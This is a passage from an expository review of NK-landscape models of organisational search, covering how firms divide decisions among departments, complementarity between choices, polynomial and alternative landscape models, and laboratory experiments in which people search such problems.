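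Even under this looser test, an organisation can rarely divide a problem into small parts. Marengo and Dosi generated random NK landscapes with 12 decisions and found that, even at very small K, the largest department needed all or nearly all of them. A little interdependence spread across the whole problem makes it nearly impossible to divide for an organisation that insists on reaching the global peak.

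### Four departments with three decisions each

As in the ninety-decision problem, when each department handles a separate block of decisions, it can try every configuration of that block. With 12 decisions in four blocks of three, this takes 4 × 8 = 32 trials, compared with 4,096 for the whole problem. If the block size stays fixed, the number of trials grows only in proportion to N, the number of decisions.

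If the departments work at the same time, they need eight rounds no matter how many blocks there are, but each department must be able to measure the results of its own block. A firm that sees only its total profit cannot tell which of four simultaneous trials raised it, so its departments have to take turns.

Frenken and colleagues simulated searchers who divide 12 decisions into equal groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Each searcher picks one of its groups at random, changes some or all of the decisions in it, and keeps the change if performance rises. On a landscape with three blocks of four, searchers with groups of four always reached the global peak, and quickly. Searchers with a single group of 12 could also reach it, but only by guessing at random, which took far longer. Searchers with groups of 1, 2 or 3 got stuck.

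Some searchers with groups of six also got stuck, because a boundary after the sixth decision cuts through the middle block. Larger departments therefore reduce the risk of getting stuck only if they contain whole blocks. With four blocks of three, groups of six contain whole blocks and always succeed, but trying every configuration takes 2 × 64 = 128 trials, compared with 32 for groups of three.

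### One link between departments

Suppose one decision in the first block affects one contribution in the second. The best setting of each block may then depend on the other, and the cover size can rise from 3 to 6. Searching the two linked blocks together takes 64 trials, and searching the other two blocks brings the total to 80. If similar links connect all the blocks, the organisation may have to search all 4,096 configurations to be certain of finding the best one. Frenken and colleagues built a problem with three modules of four decisions and a single one-way link from each module to the next, which had a cover size of 12.

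An organisation that knows where the link is needs far fewer trials. It can fix the linking decision at one value, find the best setting for the other two decisions in its block (4 trials) and for the three in the second block (8 trials), and then repeat this for the other value. That takes 24 trials, or 40 with the remaining two blocks. Cover size overstates the difficulty here because it is calculated as if departments never consult one another. It also overstates the difficulty of a centralised problem. The best choice in a peripheral decision usually changes with the core, so few peripheral decisions pass the test alone, even though a firm that knows which decisions form the core needs only the 72 trials calculated earlier.

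A firm that can accept less than the best loses little by ignoring the link. Suppose the first department chooses its best setting without regard to the second, which then does the best it can. Only one of the 12 contributions depends on the link, and each lies between 0 and 1, so the firm falls short of the global peak by at most 1/12, or 0.083. With 48 decisions, the limit is 0.021. One stray link matters less in a larger problem, even though it may double the size of the group of decisions that must change together.

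Frenken and colleagues also computed cover sizes for searchers who accept any solution within a given percentage of the global peak. The average cover size fell sharply as they relaxed the standard, which shortens the search, since each decision removed from the largest group halves the search time. They then added competition, replacing the 30 worst of 180 searchers with copies of better ones every ten trials. On the problem with three linked modules, searchers with groups of four drove out those with a group of 12, although only searchers with the group of 12 were certain to find the global peak eventually. Searchers with groups of three, which cut across the modules, were also fairly common among the survivors.

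Marengo and Dosi found the same conflict between speed and quality in problems that cannot be divided. With 12 decisions, an organisation that changed one decision at a time led for the first 180 trials but stopped at a local peak. An organisation that searched the whole problem was still improving after 3,000 trials and reached the global peak before trial 3,800. Strong competition therefore favours firms that divide their work more finely than the problem warrants.

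Frequent change favours leaving the problem undivided. When Marengo and Dosi kept replacing the problem with a new one of the same structure, organisations that did not divide it at all took over, even if it was fully decomposable. Sooner or later a change leaves a firm with a very poor configuration, and a search over all the decisions is then more likely than a divided search to find a large improvement.

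### Departments with the wrong boundaries

Suppose a company owns two shop chains like the one above, both at 000, and splits their six decisions between two departments. If each department runs one chain, each tries eight configurations and finds 111, so 16 trials raise performance from 0.60 to 0.90. The company might instead organise by function, with merchandising setting range and training in both chains and logistics setting deliveries. Merchandising tries its 16 combinations and finds none better than the present one, because a broad range and thorough training do not improve performance when deliveries are weekly. Logistics tries its four and finds that daily deliveries do not help either. After 20 trials, the company is still at 0.60.

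These departments at least judge each change by the company's overall performance. If managers look only at their own results, the search may never end. Suppose one chain has separate managers for range, training and deliveries, who take turns in that order and each choose whatever makes their own contribution highest. Starting from 001, the chain goes through

001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 100 → 101 → 001

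and then starts again. Every move raises the contribution of the manager who makes it, but the chain's performance averages 0.45 over the cycle, which is lower than at either local peak.

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated firms that divide a problem into more or fewer modules than its true structure has. Firms with too few modules search slowly and tend to settle early on an inferior design. With too many, improvements to one module disrupt the others, and in the extreme case performance never improves. Moderate disruption helps because it keeps firms from settling too soon. Even so, in the simulations, having too many modules hurt performance more than having too few, both when firms only adjusted their modules and when they could also recombine them.

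The paper illustrates this with a press account of Intel's Itanium chip. Up to 500 people worked on separate modules without knowing exactly how these would fit together. When the project's leader first assembled the modules into a plan, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Later, engineers who sped up signals in one module forced others to redo theirs, and a single change could affect the work of several hundred people.

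Marengo and Dosi note that finding the right boundaries between departments can be harder than solving the problem itself. There are 15,400 ways to divide 12 decisions into four departments of three, but only 4,096 configurations of the decisions. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite earlier work showing that designing large interacting systems is NP-complete. Finding the boundaries is much easier for a firm that can observe which parts affect which, as engineers do when they draw design structure matrices, than for one that has to infer them from its results.

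### A boss, or a search that widens in steps

A boss who rejects any change that lowers overall performance would stop the three managers' cycle. From 001, the boss would reject thorough training, which lowers performance from 0.50 to 0.40, and accept weekly deliveries, which raise it to 0.60. The boss's rule then keeps the chain at 000, where performance is better than the average of 0.45 but well short of 0.90.

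An organisation has to search widely enough to discover good configurations and then hold on to them. Rivkin and Siggelkow studied this trade-off in an earlier simulation, *Balancing Search and Stability* (2003), in which a hierarchy reviews proposals from subordinates. They found that features that widen the search usually make stabilising features more valuable, so a firm's hierarchy, incentives and department boundaries are themselves interdependent.

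In *Dealing with Complexity*, Baumann and Siggelkow examined whether a team should search the whole problem from the start or widen its search in steps. Their example is Team New Zealand, which began designing its America's Cup yacht with the hull, using only simple versions of the keel and ignoring the mast and sails. In their simulation, a team begins with a few decisions, changes only those, and judges each change only by the contributions of those decisions. When it can't improve any further, it adds more decisions, and it repeats this until it is searching the whole problem.

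The shop chain shows how this can help or hurt. Suppose the chain starts at 001 and considers only training, then adds the range, then deliveries. Thorough training contributes 0.9 and basic training 0.7, so the chain moves to 011, even though overall performance falls from 0.50 to 0.40. From 011 it may go straight to 111. Its chance of reaching the global peak is 75%, against 50% if it searches all three decisions from the start. Averaged over all eight starting configurations, however, widening the search in this order lowers the chance from 69% to 56%.

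In Baumann and Siggelkow's larger problems, the gains from adding decisions gradually outweigh the losses. With eight decisions that all affect one another, teams that added one decision at a time ended at 0.876 of the global peak on average, and teams that searched the whole problem at once ended at 0.860. Of the teams that added one decision at a time, 7.0% reached the global peak, against 5.4% of the others. Starting with a large group and then adding the rest one at a time worked almost as well (0.875 when the group had five decisions). Starting with three single decisions and then adding the other five together helped much less (0.864).

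The benefit depends on starting with a narrow focus and then widening it. Teams that considered few decisions at first but judged them by overall performance did no better than teams that searched the whole problem. Teams that never looked beyond one decision and its own contribution did considerably worse, and usually fell into cycles like that of the three managers. Baumann and Siggelkow also recommend starting with the decisions that influence many others and ending with those whose contributions depend on many others. The reverse order can be worse than searching the whole problem at once.

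The advantage of widening the search grew as the number of decisions, N, rose from 4 to 16. But K was always N − 1, so each decision also gained interactions, and the result cannot separate the effect of size from that of interdependence. With N fixed at 8, the advantage shrank as K fell and disappeared at K = 0.

Widening the search also takes time. Teams that added one decision at a time evaluated about 51 alternatives, compared with 13 for teams that searched the whole problem at once. When teams had only ten rounds, searching the whole problem was best.

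### More links inside a department

In *Effects of modularity on the organizational performance in presence of conformity*, Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall simulated an organisation with 16 decisions and four departments. Each decision depends on K others in its own department and on C decisions in each of S other departments. The departments judge changes by their own results, and sometimes also by conformity with their peers. The researchers ran 2,000 combinations of settings, fitted an equation to the results, and concluded that more interdependence within departments can raise performance once there are many links between departments.

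According to their equation, one more internal link per decision changes performance by about

−4.0% + 1.0% × C + 1.6% × S

An extra internal link lowers performance by 4% when there are no links between departments, but raises it by 3.8% when C = 3 and S = 3. In the second case the managers were cycling, so anything that made them stop would have helped. Internal links plausibly do this by giving a department more local peaks, so that it stops changing sooner and disturbs the others less.

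However, this finding rests on the fitted equation, which is doubtful in places. When S = 3 and C = 0, there are no links between departments, yet the equation still predicts a gain of 0.8% from another internal link. Without links between departments, a department with no internal links always finds its best configuration, so adding internal links can only make its search harder. Eight of the 20 combinations of C and S in the data have no links between departments, and these may have distorted the estimates. A direct comparison of performance at different values of K, with C and S held high, would be more convincing.

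Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, use the same letters in a model that divides a task between a human and an AI agent. Joint performance is highest when the AI agent continues the work of a human who has done well. They explain that theirs is not an NK model. The agents make each decision once, in a fixed order, and K is the number of past decisions that determine the next one. Performance is the share of decisions that turn out well, so there is only one peak. The agents can still fall into long runs of bad decisions, because each new decision tends to match most of the recent ones. The model is therefore informative about who should go first, but not about interactions among the decisions.

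### When the project grows

The strongest case for size comes from engineering projects, where many teams work in parallel on linked parts. Coordination commonly gets harder as a project grows, and in *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*, Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier (2003) investigate whether frequent and rich communication can control this effect or whether it is inevitable. In their mathematical model, teams make decisions about their own components and the project then combines the results. Even simple components with simple performance functions produce a rugged landscape if they depend on one another. Under some conditions the project then oscillates, or drifts towards a design that performs badly. The remedies they derive include modularisation, immediate communication and exchanging preliminary information.

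Suppose the shop chain's three managers all decide every Monday based on the previous week's choices. From 001 the chain moves to 010, then to 100 and back to 001, and its performance averages 0.40. If they instead take turns and know each other's latest choices, the average rises to 0.45. Better communication helps a little, but the cycle continues because the managers still look only at their own contributions.

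Mihm and colleagues draw on random matrix theory, and a standard result from that field suggests how size comes in. Suppose a change in one component makes the teams working on linked components adjust theirs, up or down at random, by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2 times the original change. The disturbance dies out if

0.2 × √(number of components that affect each one)

is below 1, and grows if it is above 1. If every component affects every other, projects with more than about 25 components become unstable. If each component depends on only five others, the value is about 0.45 however large the project is. Growth is harmful here only when it brings more links per component.

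Huberman and Wilkinson's *Performance Variability and Project Dynamics* models how long a project takes when work on one task can create rework on others. In their example of a software project with three modules, the teams would have 60 to 70% of their work left after a week if the modules were independent, but interactions leave them with 84 to 97%. Huberman and Wilkinson find that average completion time rises with project size, and that a hierarchical or modular structure can reduce the increase.

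A simple version of their model has no random fluctuations. Suppose that each week a task keeps 60% of its remaining work and gains extra work equal to 5% of what remains on each task linked to it. The project is finished when every task has less than 5% of its original work left. If all the tasks are linked to one another, three take 9 weeks, six take 19, eight take 59, and nine never finish. If the tasks form separate groups of three, the project takes 9 weeks with any number of groups.

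Fluctuations make larger projects slower even when the groups are separate, because a project has to wait for its slowest part. If each group independently has a 90% chance of finishing by a given date, the chance that all of them finish in time is 66% for four groups and only 19% for sixteen. Huberman and Wilkinson also find that, once the fluctuations pass a threshold, a few projects take far longer than the average. Projects that already converge slowly are affected most, so a modular structure shortens the average project and also makes very long delays less likely.

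## Interactions that reinforce one another

An NK model draws contributions at random, so its interactions help in some places and hurt in others with no pattern. In a firm, interactions may have a consistent direction. At Urban Outfitters, for example, unusual buildings and non-standard goods both make it more useful to give shop managers authority. If most interactions worked like this, NK simulations could greatly overstate how much interdependence hinders search.

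### Effects that change size and effects that change sign

Suppose each of a hundred choices raises a firm's profit by 1%, whatever the firm does elsewhere. The amount of money each choice adds then depends on all the others, so K has its largest possible value, 99. The first choice adds 1% of the original profit, and the last adds 2.7%. Yet the firm can still settle the choices one by one, just as it could at K = 0.

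When interactions change the size of a decision's effect but not which option is better, the landscape has a single peak. If there were two peaks, they would differ in at least one decision. Switching to the better option for that decision would improve one of them, so it could not be a peak. An uphill search changes each decision at most once, so it ends within N changes.

A searcher can therefore get stuck only if some interactions reverse the sign of an effect. The table gives an organisation's performance in three problems, each with two yes-or-no choices.

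| Interaction | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes size only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Reverses one effect | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Reverses both effects | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the middle row, the second choice hurts without the first and helps with it, but the first choice always helps, so a searcher can begin with that one. In the last row, each choice helps only if the other has been made, so an organisation that has made neither stays at 1. An NK problem with two decisions that affect each other produces each of the three cases a third of the time. Its four performance values are independent random numbers, so the configuration that differs from the best one in both decisions is equally likely to rank last, third or second, and these ranks produce the first, middle and last rows respectively.

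The last row is a two-way reversal, the mutual kind without which, as noted earlier, a landscape has only one peak. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026) proves a related result. Without two-way reversals, uphill steps can lead from any configuration to the peak while changing each wrong decision just once. The proof walks backwards from the peak, always taking the step that keeps performance highest. If a step on this walk ever raised performance, exchanging it with the step before would reveal two decisions that reverse each other. Without such a pair the walk goes down all the way, so its reverse goes up. (A searcher may still miss this short path, as in Kaznatcheev's six-decision example.)

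A two-way reversal does not create a second peak if a search can get around it by changing another decision. Such detours depend on one-way reversals. Srivastava and colleagues report a proof that a landscape with two-way reversals but no one-way reversals must have at least two peaks.

### Complementarity

All three rows of the table show complementarities. Porter and Siggelkow set out the definition that the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts introduced in 1990. It is stricter than the one given earlier, because the marginal benefit has to rise at every level of both choices and whatever the firm's remaining choices are. For yes-or-no choices this means

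value of both + value of neither ≥ value of the first alone + value of the second alone

The sums are 5 and 4 in the first row, 4 and 2 in the second, and 3 and 0 in the third. Complementarity therefore describes the direction of an interaction, and an interaction in either direction may or may not reverse signs.

Milgrom and Roberts wanted to explain why firms that moved from mass production to lean manufacturing had to change so many activities. The last row is the simplest model of that situation. Its two peaks are a consistent old system and a consistent new one, and a half-converted firm does worse than either.

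A problem with only complementarities can have many peaks. Combining 24 separate copies of the two-decision problem in the last row gives 48 decisions and 2^24 (about 16.8 million) peaks. An uphill search from a random start has a one-in-two chance of reaching the better peak for each copy, so it finds the global peak about once in 16.8 million searches.

If all of a problem's interactions are complementarities, a computer can solve it exactly in polynomial time, whatever its K and interaction pattern. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved this in *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization* (1981). Without restrictions on the interactions, the problem is NP-complete when K is 2 or more.

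To see why complementarity helps, imagine a firm with many branches that each make their own choices, described only by the share of branches making each choice. For each set of shares, take the best average performance that any arrangement of those choices among the branches can give. The surface formed by these best averages has no local peak below the global one, because the firm can convert its branches to the best configuration one at a time and the average rises with each conversion. In the last row of the table, it rises steadily from 1 to 2.

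Every problem has such a surface, but finding the best arrangement is normally as hard as the original problem. When all the interactions are complementarities, the choices should overlap as much as possible. For example, if half the branches make each of two choices, the same half should make both, which gives an average of 1.5, compared with 0 if no branch makes both. Branches that make a rarer choice then also make all the more common ones, so there are at most N + 1 kinds of branch. A computer can therefore evaluate any point on the surface from N + 1 performance values and climb to the top by standard methods. An organisation that must find each value by trial, changing one decision at a time, does not get this benefit.

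Substitutes have almost the opposite properties. Pahujani and Krug (2025) explain in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* that if all interactions are substitutes, an organisation can start with every choice switched off and reach any peak by switching on that peak's choices in any order. Each choice is worth having at the peak, and it is worth at least as much earlier, when fewer substitutes are in place. But finding the best peak is as hard as the NP-complete problems. Suppose every activity adds 1 to performance, and some pairs conflict, subtracting 2 if both are chosen. The best peak is then the largest set of activities without a conflict, and finding that set is a standard hard problem.

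Porter and Siggelkow note that if one activity is a substitute for all the others, a modeller can turn those substitutes into complements by treating the activity's absence as the choice. This fails with three activities that are all substitutes for one another, because redefining one of them this way turns two of the interactions into complementarities but leaves the third unchanged.

### Landscapes built from interaction effects

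Rahmandad's *Interdependence, Complementarity, and Ruggedness of Performance Landscapes* replaces the contribution tables of the NK model with a polynomial. The variable s is 1 for each choice the organisation makes and 0 for each it does not:

P = c₀ + Σ cᵢsᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖsᵢsⱼsₖ + …

There is a coefficient for every choice, every pair, every group of three and so on, which makes 2^N in all. For the shop chain described earlier, with R for a broad range, T for thorough training and D for daily deliveries, the polynomial is

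P = 0.60 − 0.20R − 0.30T − 0.10D + 0.40RT + 0.30RD + 0.20TD

Each change hurts when made alone, and every pair of changes has a positive coefficient. The shop chain is therefore another problem with only complementarities, and its peaks are the two extremes, 000 and 111.

The polynomial can reproduce any NK landscape because its 2^N coefficients can be chosen to match the landscape's 2^N performance values. The configuration with every choice off gives c₀, and each configuration with one choice on then gives the coefficient for that choice. Configurations with more choices on give the remaining coefficients in the same way, using those already found.

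Random polynomials, however, give very different landscapes from random contribution tables. Rahmandad drew the coefficients independently from a range centred on zero and ran 500 simulations for each combination of N, from 6 to 14, and M, the number of other choices that can enter a term with any given choice. At M = 1, choices interact only in pairs, and at M = N − 1 they can all interact at once. With 14 choices and every interaction present, the polynomial landscapes averaged 27 peaks and the NK landscapes averaged 1,092. The next table gives the averages for 12 choices. Its NK figures come from the published version of Rivkin and Siggelkow's study and differ slightly from those in the working paper.

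| K or M | NK, random pattern | NK, centralised pattern | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 39.3 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 32.6 | 14.9 |

K and M measure different things, as Rahmandad warns. With 12 choices, M = 1 already includes interactions between all 66 pairs, while an NK landscape with K = 1 has only 12 interactions. The polynomial landscapes are smoother even though far more pairs of choices interact. Interactions among larger groups of choices soon stop adding peaks.

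The count at full depth follows from a short calculation if the coefficients are normally distributed. Take a configuration with m choices on. Switching on another brings in 2^m new coefficients, whose sum is as likely to be negative as positive, so all the choices that are off should stay off with probability 1/2^(N−m). The m choices that are on should all stay on with probability 1/(m + 1). Adding this up over all configurations gives approximately

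1.5^(N+1) / (N + 1)

peaks, or 15 for 12 choices and 29 for 14, close to the simulations. The number still grows exponentially with N, eventually by a factor of about 1.5 per choice. An NK landscape with separate blocks grows about as fast when K is 6. With 48 choices the formula gives 8.7 million peaks, against the 5.7 trillion calculated earlier for a fully linked NK landscape.

The gap arises because neighbouring configurations share many of the polynomial's coefficients, whereas in a fully linked NK landscape their values are unrelated. To reproduce such a landscape, the polynomial needs large coefficients for large groups of choices, and these must cancel each other exactly. Rahmandad argues that such combinations are unlikely to arise by chance. Few firms would have reason to expect an interaction among ten activities to outweigh the effects of single activities and pairs. The objection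 is weaker when K is much smaller than N. Buzas and Dinitz show that main effects in the NK model then tend to be largest, and that interactions tend to be smaller the more decisions they involve.

Rahmandad's result also depends on what 0 means. In the NK model, exchanging the labels 0 and 1 makes no difference. In the polynomial, setting a choice to 0 removes all its interactions. This suits a practice a firm can adopt or leave alone, but not a choice between two equally active alternatives, such as Gallo's steel wine tanks and Mondavi's oak barrels. When Rahmandad let each choice range from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, there were significantly fewer peaks.

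The polynomial also works for choices that vary by degree. Each choice enters only to the first power, so with the others fixed, performance changes linearly with it and is highest at one end of its range. All peaks therefore lie at extreme values. The peaks also attract unequal numbers of firms. On landscapes with four peaks and gradual choices, the concentration that Rahmandad measured corresponds to shares such as 75, 19, 5 and 1% of firms, compared with 43, 28, 18 and 11% for NK landscapes with yes-or-no choices.

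### How complementarity changes the number of peaks

Rahmandad next required every pair of choices to be complementary in every setting. The resulting landscapes rarely had more than two peaks, and the number of peaks fell as N grew. Landscapes with mixed interactions also had fewer peaks when a larger share of the interactions were complementary.

The way Rahmandad drew the coefficients helps to explain the decline. Single choices had coefficients between −20 and 20, whatever N was, and each pair began with a coefficient between 0 and 20. Adding choices therefore gave each choice more pairings that favoured turning it on, while the range of its own coefficient stayed the same. The configuration with everything off is a peak only if all N single coefficients are negative, which happens once in 1,024 landscapes for 10 choices and once in 16,384 for 14.

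The 24 separate pairs also have only complementarities, yet they produce 16.8 million peaks, so complementarity does not guarantee few peaks. The number stays low when each choice has many partners whose combined benefits outweigh its cost. For a firm in that position, more interactions make the search easier. Porter and Siggelkow report similar exploratory results: stronger interactions could make landscapes smoother if all of them were complementary.

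In Rahmandad's simulations, firms chose the configuration that looked best after random errors had distorted the coefficients. These mistakes also did less harm when more interactions were complementary, contrary to earlier theory. But the effect on performance depended on the 100 fully complementary landscapes in the sample of 1,000, and was not significant without them.

Rahmandad then let firms innovate by redrawing some of the coefficients and keeping the new ones if performance improved. Over time the interactions became more complementary and the number of peaks fell, sometimes to one. With ten choices, the number of peaks fell fastest when each innovation redrew 256 of the 1,024 coefficients. This process might take an industry from several workable designs to a dominant one without any change in N.

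### Valente's alternative

Valente's *Pseudo-NK* keeps the idea that difficulty comes from interdependence but drops the NK model's random tables. He objects that two decisions in the NK model either interact or do not, so a modeller cannot make one link stronger than another. He also objects that a modeller cannot put known facts about a problem into the tables, such as where its good solutions lie. Finally, he finds the NK model awkward to combine with a market model, because a simulated firm makes a few sudden improvements separated by long runs of failure.

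In his model each choice x can take any numerical value, and its contribution is highest when it hits a target that depends on the other choices:

contribution of i = 1 / (1 + |xᵢ − targetᵢ|)

targetᵢ = constant + Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ

The coefficient a sets the strength of each link. Valente counts two choices as interdependent only if changing one can reverse the sign of the other's effect, since otherwise the best value of each does not depend on the other.

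With two choices, the landscape is a single hill with four ridges. If a = 0, the ridges run parallel to the axes and a search that changes one choice at a time always reaches the top. As a grows, the ridges turn, and a searcher on a ridge may find that changing either choice alone leads downhill. In Valente's tests, the two links are equally strong and opposite in sign. The formulas imply that in this case, at a = 0.25, a searcher on a ridge gets stuck if the choice further from its best value is more than about 0.94 away. The threshold falls to 0.33 at a = 0.5, and at a = 1 the searcher gets stuck anywhere on the ridge. A firm that could change both choices together would follow the ridge to the top.

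Valente also tested 24 choices divided into separate groups of equal size. The average performance searchers reached fell as the groups grew, as in the NK model, but it fell less when the links were weak. His searchers made between 160 and 300 improvements each, whereas none made more than 16 on NK landscapes with K = 3. His model is easier to use for gradual improvement, but it also assumes the shape of the landscape, and he offers no evidence that real problems are single hills with ridges.

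### Interactions that depend on other choices

Empirical work on firms supports complementarity in some cases but not others. In Porter and Siggelkow's review, a study of steel finishing lines found large productivity gains from groups of personnel practices and little or none from single practices. A survey of 383 European firms found gains when firms changed their structures, processes and boundaries together, but no gain or even a loss when they changed only two of the three. This pattern resembles the problem with values 1, 0, 0 and 2.

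Other studies found few complementarities or none. US survey data for 1977 to 1996 showed very few among work practices. Job rotation and self-managed teams were complementary, but each lowered productivity by itself, and using both left it about the same as using neither. A study of emergency call centres found no complementarity between information technology and call-takers' skills.

Favourable results may also reflect selection. Firms tend to keep practices that fit together, as Rahmandad's innovating firms did, so the interactions among practices in use may be more complementary than those a firm would encounter if it tried something new.

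Porter and Siggelkow doubt that a given pair of activities is always either complements or substitutes. In the 1980s the clothing company Liz Claiborne could sell everything it made if it delivered at the start of the season. Faster design and faster communication with suppliers were then substitutes, since a firm that was already on time gained nothing from more speed. In the 1990s department stores wanted to reorder during the season, and the two became complements. Managers' failure to fully notice the change contributed to the company's decline.

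The same two activities can also interact differently in different firms. Vanguard gained more from managing investments itself once it also sold its own funds, partly because it passed the savings on to investors as part of its low-cost strategy. Many other fund companies do only one of the two, which they probably wouldn't if the activities were complements everywhere. A rival that copied both choices without Vanguard's strategy might gain nothing.

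In Porter and Siggelkow's numerical example, changing the value of one combination is enough to turn complements into substitutes. Three activities are worth 0 if a firm adopts none, 1 if it adopts any one, 3 for any two and 6 for all three. Every pair is complementary. If all three together are worth 4 instead, the activities in each pair are complements when the firm hasn't adopted the third and substitutes when it has, although there is still one peak. If all three together are worth only 2, each pair is a separate peak.

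A polynomial with positive coefficients for pairs and negative ones for groups of three can represent such cases. The Milgrom and Roberts definition rules them out, and in the NK model their number is random. For firms, the most plausible of these models seems to be a polynomial with mostly small groups of interacting choices and both positive and negative coefficients. The evidence that the interaction between two choices depends on a third still comes mainly from studies of single firms, and tests on large samples usually estimate one average interaction for all the firms.

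A study of car assembly plants concluded that a bundle of flexible production practices was best for every plant, but when John Paul MacDuffie and Siggelkow reanalysed the data, only work practices such as formal teams had the same benefit everywhere. Personnel practices such as continuing training were worth more in plants that built newer models, and how far these practices complemented low inventories depended on how much the parts varied between models.

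## People searching NK problems in the laboratory

The simulated searchers described so far follow rules that a researcher wrote, and most of them change one decision at a time. Laboratory experiments replace them with people. *Search on Rugged Landscapes* (Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher, 2014) introduced a design that several later experiments build on. Participants combine design features into pictures for alien customers, and a hidden NK landscape determines what the customers pay for each picture. In the 2014 version, the aim was to find the single picture with the highest payoff.

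### Success, failure and the length of a step

When participants made a picture that beat their best so far, they made small changes to it. After failures, they gradually changed more features at once. This experiment is one source for the figure mentioned earlier, that people change about two and a half decisions per step on average.

K affected this behaviour only indirectly, by changing how often people succeeded. In a problem with ten decisions and K = 0, someone who starts at random and tries switching each decision once can expect about five successes in ten trials. At K = 9, every new configuration is a fresh random draw, so the chance that it is the best so far is one in two on the first trial, one in three on the second, and so on, which gives about two successes in ten trials. A person who widens the search after each failure will therefore take longer steps at K = 9, even without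 knowing K.

Participants also explored too much, giving up the search for small improvements too early. If only one of ten possible single changes would improve a configuration, a searcher who gives up after three failures will miss it 70% of the time. Giving up early is a mistake only if nearby configurations tend to perform similarly. The table shows the average share of contributions that stay the same when a searcher changes one, two or three decisions, if the interactions are random.

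| | 1 changed | 2 changed | 3 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10, K = 2 | 70% | 47% | 29% |
| N = 10, K = 5 | 40% | 13% | 3% |
| N = 10, K = 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| N = 100, K = 5 | 94% | 88% | 83% |

With ten decisions and K = 5, a typical human step keeps so little of the old configuration that it is almost a random jump, but the same step would be a small adjustment if there were a hundred decisions. With ten decisions and K = 9, no step is too long, because near and distant configurations are equally promising. How wasteful people's steps are therefore depends on both N and K, but the 2014 conclusions concern only K.

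### Later versions of the game

In *Evolutionary Behavioral Economics*, Benincasa (2020), working with Marco Faillo and Billinger, gave 72 students two landscapes to search. Both had ten decisions (N = 10), but one had K = 0 and a single peak, while the other had K = 5 and 32 peaks. Half the students had ten trials on each landscape, and half had twenty, which is close to the length of the 2014 task.

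Students with less time took longer steps on both landscapes, which seemed to help somewhat on the smooth one and hurt on the rugged one. The starting point may explain part of the benefit, because all the students unknowingly began at the worst configuration. When K = 0, that configuration is the exact opposite of the global peak, so every change improves it, and changing all ten decisions at once would have reached the peak in one trial. Long steps would have helped less from a random start. The prizes may also have encouraged risky moves, since only the best three of the 18 students in each session won one.

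Richter, Janjic and colleagues (2023), in *Managing exploration in organizations*, ran four studies with 444 people in total. N was again ten, K was 2 or 9, and each game lasted 40 rounds. Participants earned the payoff of every round, so trying a poor picture cost them money. In some groups, a virtual manager regularly commented on participants' results and asked them to justify their choices. These participants searched for longer and took longer steps, although the comments gave them no new information. The comments had this effect without the requests for justification, but not when they came from a colleague or a subordinate, so the length of a step depends on who comments as well as on the problem.

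This design is less suited to measuring the effect of K, because Richter and colleagues used the same two landscapes in all four studies, whereas simulations average over dozens or hundreds. They also told participants which kind of customer they faced, for instance that certain symbols were favourites (K = 2) or that the overall look mattered more (K = 9). Any difference between the two games could come from K, from the particular landscapes or from these hints. Moreover, at K = 9 every untried picture is as promising as any other, so no search method does better on average than trying new pictures at random.

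Billinger, Srikanth and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and exploitation in complex search tasks*, separate the choice of whether to keep searching from the choice of how far to look, which the earlier experiment had treated as one. Good early results raised people's idea of what was possible and kept them searching longer. More recent results influenced how radical their changes were, especially towards the end. A model with a single rule for both choices can therefore mispredict how people react to feedback. These conclusions, too, concern feedback, not the number of decisions.

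### More peaks with the same five decisions

Difficulty can also vary while the decisions and the best solution stay the same. In *How do you search for the best alternative?*, Sommer, Bendoly and Kavadias (2020) had groups of three run a simulated lemonade stand. Participants chose the price, the lemon content, the sugar content, one of two colours and one of three locations. The simplest version had no local peaks, and the location only raised or lowered profit by a fixed amount. In the middle version the best recipe depended on the location, and the hardest version added further local peaks. The global peak was the same in all three.

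The experiment had two stages of 15 minutes each. Some participants worked alone first and then together, and others did the reverse. A computer program presented as a market analyst gave vague praise when a solution improved on earlier ones, and otherwise gave no feedback. Before the experiment, 478 people took a comprehension test, and the researchers excluded two who remained confused.

Groups that worked together did better on the simple problem, and people who worked separately did better on the complex one. Trying a wide variety of solutions helped only on complex problems, and trying more solutions did not consistently help. People are often advised to work alone first and then together, but Sommer and colleagues found that this approach did relatively poorly on the hardest version of the problem.

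Working separately helps partly because it gives several independent chances of finding the best peak. If one searcher has a 30% chance of finding it, three who search independently have a 66% chance that at least one of them will. A group that searches together would have to be more than twice as likely to find it as a single person to match that. If one searcher already has a 90% chance, the others can add little, and a group's ability to build quickly on its best idea matters more.

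N was five in every condition, so the experiment measures the effect of extra peaks and not of extra decisions.

### Problems with a structure that people can learn

In an NK landscape the contributions are random numbers, so a person has little to guide a long jump. In *Cognitive microfoundations of search*, Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and Amidi used a game with a rugged landscape whose structure players can work out, which let the researchers distinguish small steps, undirected jumps and jumps based on an understanding of the problem. Across three studies with 375 people, those with stronger cognitive abilities, such as sustained attention, took more small steps and made fewer undirected jumps. The studies compared people rather than problems of different sizes.

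Vuculescu and colleagues also analysed how people solved a problem of this kind, called H-XOR, whose good solutions are hierarchical. Two neighbouring choices work as a pair if they differ (01 or 10), two pairs work as a group of four if they are opposites (0110 or 1001), and so on upwards. Every arrangement of working pairs is a local peak for a searcher who changes one choice at a time, so there are 2^(N/2) local peaks. With eight choices, two of the 16 local peaks are global, so if each pair settles at random on 01 or 10, the search reaches a global peak one time in eight.

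Players also reversed, mirrored or swapped whole groups of choices. When Vuculescu and colleagues wrote these moves into a search program, the same problem became much smoother.

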